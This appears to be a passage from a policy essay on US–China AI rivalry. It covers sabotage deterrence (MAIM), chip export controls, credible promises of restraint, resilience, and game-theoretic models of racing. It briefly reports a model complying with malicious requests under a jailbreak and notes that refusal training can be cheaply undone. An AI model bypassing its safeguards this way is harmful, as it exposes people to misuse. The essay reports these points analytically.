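The TIME op-ed says the United States must make clear that dangerous AI projects will provoke "retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja instead describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear development. Their description is clearer, since B would act before A had attacked anyone, but it makes "deterrence" sound less apt. B deters A if A decides to give up a project or not to start it, but if B just disables the project, A may be just as determined to pursue it.

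Such sabotage would technically be preventive, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They are responding to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The self-defence argument is strongest if A's project would put B at A's mercy, but B would have to judge this before the project was finished.

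MAIM could still be deterrence by denial, but Rehman and colleagues see a problem with this too. A would lose its AI programme either by giving way or through successful sabotage by B, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Some invented numbers show when this objection works. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to A and a sabotaged one is worth nothing. If p is the chance that B disables the project, the bid is worth 10(1 − p) on average. If A also gets nothing by giving way, it will carry on unless sabotage is certain to succeed. But suppose that A can keep ordinary AI work worth 3 if it gives way, and would lose this work too in an attack. A then does better to give way if

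10(1 − p) < 3,

so B's threat works when p is above 0.7. If A also had to spend 1 on preparing for sabotage, a chance above 0.6 would be enough, though the preparations might make B's attack less likely to succeed.

In their reply to Rehman and colleagues, Hendrycks and Khoja would direct the threat at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave A free to develop AI in safer ways. A would then have something to keep by complying, whereas it would have little to gain if B threatened every advanced AI project. B therefore needs to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services both to avoid mistakes and to give A a reason to comply.

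Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence broadly, as shaping others' perception of risk to influence what they do. On this view, B can deter A without specifying an exact threshold in advance. But they also say that MAIM would be useful even if A pursued superintelligence whatever the consequences. A would have to divert resources from research to defence, and if it kept hardening its project despite repeated warnings, B could more easily justify stronger action. These may be real benefits, but they come from slowing A down and exposing its intentions. The word "deterrence" fits only where A holds back or chooses a safer course because of the threat.

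### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues are open to building superintelligence eventually. In their conclusion, they hope that AI will make countries richer while the threat of sabotage keeps any one of them from seizing a monopoly. Leaders would then have more to gain from trade and might become more willing to cooperate. In this calmer period, states could begin a slow intelligence recursion that could eventually produce a superintelligence. The project would have multilateral supervision, a low tolerance for risk, and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

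Absolute suppression would thus be temporary and would apply to a state that tried to build superintelligence alone. The two sides would still need to limit the gap between them under the supervised project, since B would be unlikely to agree to it if A could take the results for itself.

The states may not have long to reach such an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM could slow AI progress but probably not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually let developers advance without huge data centres. Barnett and Scher add that B might run out of ways to sabotage A as A strengthened its defences. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to give way to a more verifiable arrangement. They think the threats would encourage this, because each side would rather have some visibility into the other's project and some leverage over it than enter an all-out race.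 Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience from the start.

Barnett and Scher also doubt that settling the rivalry would be enough. Even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

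## The case for holding the rival back and keeping the lead

Under MAIM, neither superpower gets far ahead, because each would sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Some officials and AI developers instead think the world would be safest with their own side well ahead, and they want to hold the rival back to keep that lead.

Most people who make this case in public are American, and the United States currently leads, so it would be state A in the earlier example. There, the state with a reason to attack was B, which was falling behind. But a leader can also have a reason to act if it expects its rival to catch up and then overtake it. It may want to use its advantages, such as control over the supply of chips, while it still has them.

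### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

In September 2022 the United States changed the goal of its export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the country had previously followed a "sliding scale" in certain key technologies, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said that for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

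The older policy made sense if the American lead would last without effort to maintain it. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan recalled that American policymakers had long seen China as a copycat, a few steps behind in the same race, and had assumed that the American lead was durable and perhaps even self-sustaining.

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before. If the leader always sells the rival chips that are two generations old, the rival's chips will keep improving but will always be a quarter as fast as the best. If the leader instead never sells the rival anything better than today's two-generation-old chips, then after three more generations the best chips will be 32 times as fast as the rival's.

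Both policies are forms of relative suppression, since success depends on the gap between the two sides. Officials who followed the sliding scale could tell when they had done enough, but those who want the largest possible lead never reach that point, because any progress by the rival makes the lead smaller than it could have been. In practice, the second policy is hard to distinguish from absolute suppression.

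Besides holding others back, Sullivan wanted to invest at home, attract foreign scientists and work more closely with allies. He pointed to the $52 billion that Congress had just approved for American chipmaking and research. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. From this he concluded that export controls could not only keep a rival from acquiring technology but also harm it and, over time, weaken its forces on the battlefield.

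Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and supercomputer parts. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the department's stated purpose was to stop China from acquiring items that could help modernise its armed forces. To close loopholes, the department extended the rules a year later to less powerful chips, more chipmaking equipment and more countries.

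*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power, rather than semiconductors. Some of the people behind the 2022 rules may already have had this in mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names among them Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. But it says the administration's concern about AGI grew after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the rules. Washington therefore had the controls before AGI became a major reason to keep them.

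### Amodei's two worlds

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, directly connects chip controls with lasting dominance. He wrote it in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come close to the performance of leading American models at a lower cost. DeepSeek's success with limited hardware might make the controls seem pointless.

Amodei thinks cheaper training won't let a country with few chips catch up. If engineers find a way to train the same model for half the money, he expects companies to spend at least as much as before and train a better model, because better models are worth so much. American companies can use the same discovery on a larger stock of chips, so they would stay ahead. Amodei also guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold each year, which would make DeepSeek's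 saving fairly ordinary.

He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips, and thought that what happened next would depend on whether China had them too.

If China could get the chips needed for powerful AI, the world would be *bipolar*. Amodei doubts that the balance would last, because China has a large industrial base and could direct more of its talent and money to military uses of AI. It might then take a commanding lead in everything. If China could not get the chips, the world would be *unipolar*, at least for a time, with powerful AI only in the United States and allied countries. Because AI can help build better AI, those countries might be able to turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

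Amodei believes that only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade, but hiding ten or a hundred billion would be much harder.

His unipolar world comes close to a decisive strategic advantage for the United States and its allies. He prefers it to a bipolar world largely because he thinks parity would not last. He gives reasons why China might pull ahead, but he does not explain how it would then overcome American nuclear forces, which in Fearon's view would still protect American vital interests. If parity would be tolerable, the case for seeking a commanding lead is much weaker.

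In a footnote, Amodei says he wants to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI for science, medicine and quality of life. The distinction is reasonable, but export controls are a blunt way to apply it, because the same chips can train a model for medical research or for weapons design. Without enough chips of its own, China would depend on foreign AI services for many of these benefits, and on other governments to allow access.

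### How large a lead, and what it would buy

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the best American and allied models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in ability by 2028. It puts the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, but says such estimates are uncertain.

Anthropic worries most about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with powerful AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, but AI may remove that need. The company also expects AI to change the military balance quickly, since a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. It cites its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure.

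A long lead is also supposed to make AI safer. When developers are closely matched, each has a reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers already take less care. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

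The lead would come mainly from *compute*, the chips used to train and run AI. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres, and using *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington stopped all three.

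Anthropic gives no calculation behind the figure of 12 to 24 months. The safety benefit would depend on how American developers used the time. If they were 18 months ahead and spent six of those months on extra testing, they would still be a year ahead. But they could not use the same six months to extend their lead, and in Anthropic's favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. A lead over China also would not end the competition among American companies. OpenAI could still rush out a model to beat Google, even if DeepSeek were far behind.

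Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese developers. That is a reason to want independent evidence that a longer lead would make American companies more careful, though it doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong.

### The same lead seen from Beijing

If the policy works and the United States ends up two years ahead with its lead still growing, China will be in the position that American officials wanted to avoid for themselves. A state that stops a rival from gaining a decisive advantage may gain one itself, which gives the rival the same motive to attack. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* bluntly summarises Amodei's proposal as life under all-powerful American-owned AI instead of all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

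In the worked example based on Fearon's model, B attacks only if it expects A's odds of winning a war to rise past about 58 per cent. Export controls that only keep the odds where they are give B no new reason to attack, but controls that produce a commanding and growing lead for A might raise the odds past that threshold. The objection is therefore much stronger against Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" than against the sliding scale.

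Anthropic's reasons for wanting a lead would not reassure Beijing. It says democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states", and that a lead would give Washington leverage over China on trade and strategic competition. This is very close to Fearon's view that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. Anthropic does say there is no point at which one side has won the competition for good. But it also argues that more compute leads to better algorithms and then to "a durable lead in AI itself", and a Chinese official might see little difference between a durable lead and a permanent win.

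Supporters can reply that governments differ in their intentions and political systems. Amodei stresses that the Chinese government has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and he expects it to be much less restrained if it can match the United States in AI. Anthropic says it has no quarrel with the Chinese people and would worry about any powerful authoritarian government with advanced AI. This is a serious argument for someone who has to choose which country should lead, because voters, courts and a free press can restrain an elected government in ways that have no real equivalent in China.

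To answer the objection, however, the reply would also have to show that a democracy with a decisive advantage would not use it to threaten other states, even under later governments. Voters and courts protect a country's own citizens much more than they protect foreigners. The reply would also have to show that China's leaders would believe in this restraint firmly enough to stake their country's survival on it. If they doubted it, they could still attack, even if their doubts were unfounded. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic weapons, but Stalin still built a bomb as fast as he could rather than rely on American restraint.

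Another possible reply is that China would accept an American lead because attacking would do China too much harm. Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression, and in Fearon's model B accepts being eclipsed if war would be harmful enough. But this deterrent works best once the lead exists, and the danger is greater while the lead is growing and China still has a chance to stop it.

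Sullivan thinks diplomacy can contain this danger. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the Biden administration's approach as "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry closely to keep it from becoming a conflict. He believes this approach could survive even the arrival of very powerful AI. His experience is encouraging, but it comes from a period when few governments expected the next few years of AI progress to permanently settle the balance of power.

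### Planning to intervene

If export controls did not hold China back, the United States would have to decide whether to go further. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* makes two recommendations about that decision. They are the views of Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme. CNAS itself takes no institutional positions (CNAS 2025).

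Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. His advice to keep American technology out of China's AI development applies from the start. His proposed exercise deals with an intervention, which would have to come before China succeeded. But he warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved, so he recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems.

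The report's executive summary and list of recommendations do not mention physical attack, but Stokes was more explicit at an online event about it. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, according to a South China Morning Post article excerpted in ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes*. These measures could include state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to the article.

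Headlines then made this sound more like a plan. The South China Morning Post said Stokes had urged the United States "to consider military strikes". An entry in an OECD database of AI incidents went further with the headline *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), although Stokes wanted agencies to study strikes as a contingency. The entry's summary, written by an AI system, also refers to a proposal.

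The Chinese reply was a commentary in the state-run Global Times, not a government statement. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that some of these ideas could become official policy because many people move between CNAS and government. It also argued that no country's infrastructure would be secure if others could label its supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The commentary acknowledged that Stokes himself had warned of severe tensions and military escalation.

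The headlines misreported a contingency as a proposal, but the commentary had some basis. Governments study many operations they never carry out, and it is better to discover the problems with a strike in an exercise than in a crisis. Still, a government that works out what intelligence would justify an attack is a step closer to being able to order one. Chinese officials who read about such work would have good reason to protect or hide their data centres, which would make it harder for Washington to follow China's progress.

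Earlier RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), suggest what Stokes's exercise might reveal. Participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials with the same intelligence reports could therefore disagree about an attack because they defined AGI differently.

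Even the mildest measures can be dangerous. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories. The ruling shows how a policy meant to avoid a later conflict could cause an earlier one, though it is not evidence of what China would do.

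### American chip policy in December 2026

The United States has not consistently followed Sullivan's aim. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that a company could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, and that independent testers had to check the chips in the United States.

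Officials defended the sales on different grounds from Sullivan's. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had argued that shutting American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. On this view, selling American products to its rival helps the United States keep its lead.

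Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, at least for now. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, but announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, without explaining why. Beijing had also been restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, and according to Financial Express about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

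On 16 November the Trump administration also restricted the rental of American chips abroad, one of the loopholes Anthropic had complained about. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 760 H200s, far below the millions of chips Amodei had in mind. Data centres that already rent out more than this must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Exporters also need licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where, as Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports, Washington sees an unusually high risk that chips will end up in China. The rule exempts systems used by online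 retailers and social media companies.

The administration was divided over the rule. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that the department had earlier advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, which the House of Representatives passed in January but the Senate had not passed by May. Companies might therefore challenge the rule in court.

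The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and the Commerce Department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. An obvious option, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, was to let the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire as scheduled later that month.

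Washington has never let Nvidia sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China. But Head Topics reports that Trump, in a Fox News interview the week of the new rule, suggested Washington could allow such sales in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced. The H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's best when the company stopped shipping it. Selling China chips on these terms would bring back something very like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

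## The case for removing the motive to attack

Export controls and sabotage both work by holding a rival's AI back. Some writers would instead give states less reason to fear a rival's AI. The leading state, A, could promise never to use its AI to threaten the survival of its rival, B. B could prepare to withstand whatever A's AI might do. Or A and B could agree not to build a superintelligence.

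Promises and preparations would let both sides keep improving their AI. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be a form of absolute suppression, but it would apply to both sides, and neither would have to attack the other to achieve it.

### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest think the United States should consider a strategy of *restraint*, which means convincing other states that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made this easy. The United States could keep its lead and go on competing in other ways. They think restraint would serve its own interests, because a preventive war with China would do great harm to the United States even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war against the Soviet Union.

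The obstacle is the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide into two parts. The *power shift problem* is that whatever restrains A now, such as the fear of losing trade, may not restrain it once it is dominant. The *type shift problem* is that A's intentions may change. A more aggressive government may take office, or leaders who meant the promise may find the power hard to resist once they have it. B can't learn much about this from how American leaders behave today, because none of them has held so much power.

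A can make its promise more convincing by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of *costly signal*, according to when A incurs the cost and whether A can avoid it by keeping the promise.

| Signal | When A pays | Does keeping the promise spare A the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that A would lose its reputation by breaking |
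| Sunk costs | Now | No | Money already spent on making AI respect other states' sovereignty |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | A commitment to keep paying for that research |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, A gets the cost back | Assets that a third party returns if A keeps its word |

B would learn very little from seeing A bear sunk and instalment costs. An aggressive A would willingly bear them to avoid an attack and then use its dominance anyway. It would have more reason to do so than a restrained A, because it stands to gain more from getting through the dangerous period.

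Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising, since they give A a reason to keep its word later. But tying hands relies on somebody punishing A for breaking its word. American voters might not mind their president breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to impose penalties that mattered. Reducible costs avoid this problem by using assets that A has already handed over. But those assets would have to be worth more to A than dominance, and it is hard to think of any that are.

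### How large the penalty has to be

Patell and Guest adapt earlier models by Fearon and Powell to work out when a promise would hold. In their game, A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first makes a promise and accepts a penalty for breaking it. B then decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to trample B.

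The paper leaves the payoffs as symbols, so suppose that each side loses 4 if there is an attack and B loses 20 if A tramples it. Trampling B is worth 10 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. If B doesn't attack and A keeps its promise, both get 0.

An aggressive A would gain 10 from trampling B, so with a penalty of 6 it would still gain 4 by breaking its promise. With a penalty of 12, it would lose 2, so it would keep the promise. B could then leave A alone without knowing whether A was aggressive. In general, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from trampling. A sunk cost of 12 would not deter A, because A would have incurred it whether or not it kept the promise.

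The power shift problem makes such a penalty very hard to find. If AI made A far richer, a loss that looks enormous today might become trivial, while trampling could give A control over every rival.

The type shift problem matters when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive A. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today but thinks A might turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the chance of this is *p*, B loses 20*p* on average by leaving A alone and 4 by attacking. B therefore attacks if it puts the chance above 4/20, or 20 per cent. A penalty of more than 10 would solve this problem too, as long as the temptation did not grow with A's power.

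Under the same threshold, restraint is easier if B is unsure that A will become dominant. Suppose B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage and thinks A is 60 per cent likely to abuse it. A then has to lower B's estimate of abuse from 60 to 20 per cent, which is hard to do with a promise. If B instead thinks A has only an even chance of gaining the advantage, the overall risk to B is 30 per cent, and A only has to lower the estimate of abuse from 60 to 40 per cent.

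Patell and Guest think real governments are in this more favourable position. Rivals may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to gain one, or that it would want to use one against them. They may also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to last until they catch up.

B's threshold also depends on how much harm it expects to suffer if it attacks. If war would be almost as bad for B as being trampled, at 16 rather than 4, B would tolerate a risk of being trampled of up to 80 per cent. This should make an all-out attack very unlikely. But *The Manhattan Trap* points out that B might expect to keep the fighting limited, for example by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and B would then need more reassurance to refrain from attacking.

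### Making the promise hard to break

A could try to remove its ability to dominate B, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. A might build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against other states, even if A orders it to. If B were sure that such a guarantee worked, it would not need to trust A's intentions.

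But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo much of its refusal training. B would also have to be sure that A had no secret AI elsewhere. Even a harmless model might help with research that later produced a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to work on a successor that lacked the guarantee, but they warn that the same technique could make bad principles permanent or stop developers from correcting an AI with faulty goals.

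A could also put something valuable in escrow, for example by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If A attacked B, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. If A were dominant, it might be able to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and B at the same time. This is one of the better proposals, because A loses little by keeping its word and the arrangement doesn't need a date for returning the chips. It does not cover chips that A keeps at home.

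Patell and Guest also discuss *active shields*, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology. These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of A's arsenal. A would have an incentive to fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and B would have an incentive to hide a real one to keep them locked. A version that disabled any missile crossing a certain border would be simpler, since the missile would only need to detect its own location. Another proposal is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to A's military data centres if it launches a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked a little like this, because UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

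Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today. They propose less drastic steps for the nearer term. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand more control over first strikes and covert action. The wording of any new law would matter, because a first strike by AI-enabled weapons might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. A 2014 war powers bill, which Congress never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. There is also a risk that China would take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were about to arrive.

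Diplomacy can help too, though a private assurance is easy to give and so proves little. Regular meetings would give B fresh evidence about whether A's intentions were changing and let both sides negotiate stronger commitments. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could serve these purposes, but talks alone would not bind either government.

*The Manhattan Trap* is much more pessimistic about promises, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh the other incentives when a state's survival is at stake. This seems right if B is certain of A's coming dominance, because nothing A could pledge would be worth as much as what A stood to gain. If B is uncertain, several weak measures together might lower its fear enough to make an attack look like the worse gamble, but they would stop working if B became convinced that A was about to succeed.

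### Preparing for a rival's AI

B could reduce its dependence on A's promises by making itself harder to trample. In the game above, suppose that B's preparations cut the harm from A's AI from 20 to 8. B would then attack only if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 50 per cent, rather than above 20 per cent. The preparations would still protect B after a change of government in A, as long as they worked against whatever A had invented.

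Mazarr, a RAND analyst, proposes a strategy centred on resilience, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", as an alternative to MAIM because he thinks threats of sabotage are neither believable nor safe. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that their intelligence would not be good enough to justify starting a war, especially as nobody can say when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack.

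Mazarr also thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, each side's second-strike capability kept the peace, and the superpowers needed to escape the standing threat of a first strike. He wants states to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate against an AI-enabled attack, so that no attacker could expect to get away with one.

His strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, including early signs of accidents and misuse. It would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Finally, it would protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating important facilities, and prepare the rest of society for attacks on services such as power and water.

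Mazarr's aim of not falling behind concerns relative position, but he would pursue it through American investment rather than by slowing China down. Frelinger and Mueller likewise say their Rideout strategy is meant neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it. They want the United States to make AI infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

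Most of these measures would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Better protection for power grids, for example, also helps against criminals. But protecting A does not reassure B. If A hides and fortifies its data centres, B has just as much to fear from A's AI and, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, may attack before the work is finished. Reducing B's motive to attack means making B more resilient, which A would have to accept even though it would lose some of its advantage.

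Mazarr's proposals also conflict with each other. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but if both countries hide and disperse their facilities, each will know less about the other's AI. The promise not to attack also has a commitment problem. B could sincerely make it while the two sides were closely matched, then break it if it became convinced that A was about to gain a permanent lead.

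Mazarr replies that such a moment is unlikely to come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years between a scientific advance and its practical use. He thinks leaders will see this and stay calm. He accepts that this could change if one side faced a single threshold at which it might suffer strategic defeat. Then perhaps neither side would have time to finish preparing for the other's AI.

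### Would a state keep a joint limit?

Katzke and Futerman would remove the source of the danger by having the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence. The usual objection is that each would cheat. In this kind of situation, which game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*, both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does.

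*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race to superintelligence is instead a *trust dilemma*. In its illustration, both states get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should therefore do what it expects its rival to do, since racing gets it 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, and holding back gets it 10 rather than 2 if the rival holds back. Both racing and both holding back are *equilibria*, outcomes in which neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

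Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would overpower any army, and argue that this makes winning alone worth little. Rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. If its makers lose control of the superintelligence, nobody can stop it. If they keep control, a handful of people will have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which may end its democracy.

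With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If that probability is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. In another example in the same paper, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent, so the inspections would have to be fairly good after all.

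### When the risk outweighs the prize

Other models estimate how dangerous AI must be before a state would rather keep an agreement than break it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple rule. If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, a state that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back once it puts the chance of disaster above 10 per cent. Below that, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the essay's model, this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

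How bad it would be to lose still affects how much each state needs to trust the other. In the essay's model, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, if losing is only as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as the disaster, the required confidence rises to 80 per cent. A state that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage could therefore sincerely want an agreement but not trust its rival enough to keep it.

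*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. In the model, one of them is certain to develop AGI first. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, both bear the added risk.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a country keeping to the normal pace has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. The results for two possible costs of the added risk are:

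| Choices | Added risk costs each country 1 | Added risk costs each country 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the cost is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 instead of 6. When the cost is 3, a country loses by accelerating alone, so both can keep to the normal pace. The threshold is a cost of 2, the average gain to a country from improving its odds of coming first. Abraham and colleagues don't claim to know whether the cost in the real race is above or below that threshold. They think the United States and China will keep accelerating unless both come to see the risks as greater than the prize.

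The second model spreads the race over many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Cooperation can last in this model even if the prize is larger than the risk, provided that the normal pace brings greater benefits than accelerating in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. But the benefits of waiting matter less as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, so an agreement that worked for years could fail just as the danger became serious. It is also unclear whether the normal pace brings greater benefits, since companies now earn a great deal by releasing better models quickly.

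### A moratorium in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium would serve each state's own interests. In their model, which has not yet been peer reviewed, a state gets a payoff of 1 for winning the race safely. If the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both suffer a cost *C*, measured relative to the value of a safe win. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses faces no such risk but is less likely to win.

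For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma, so they may both pause or both race. Above 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by cutting corners when luck plays a larger part in who wins.

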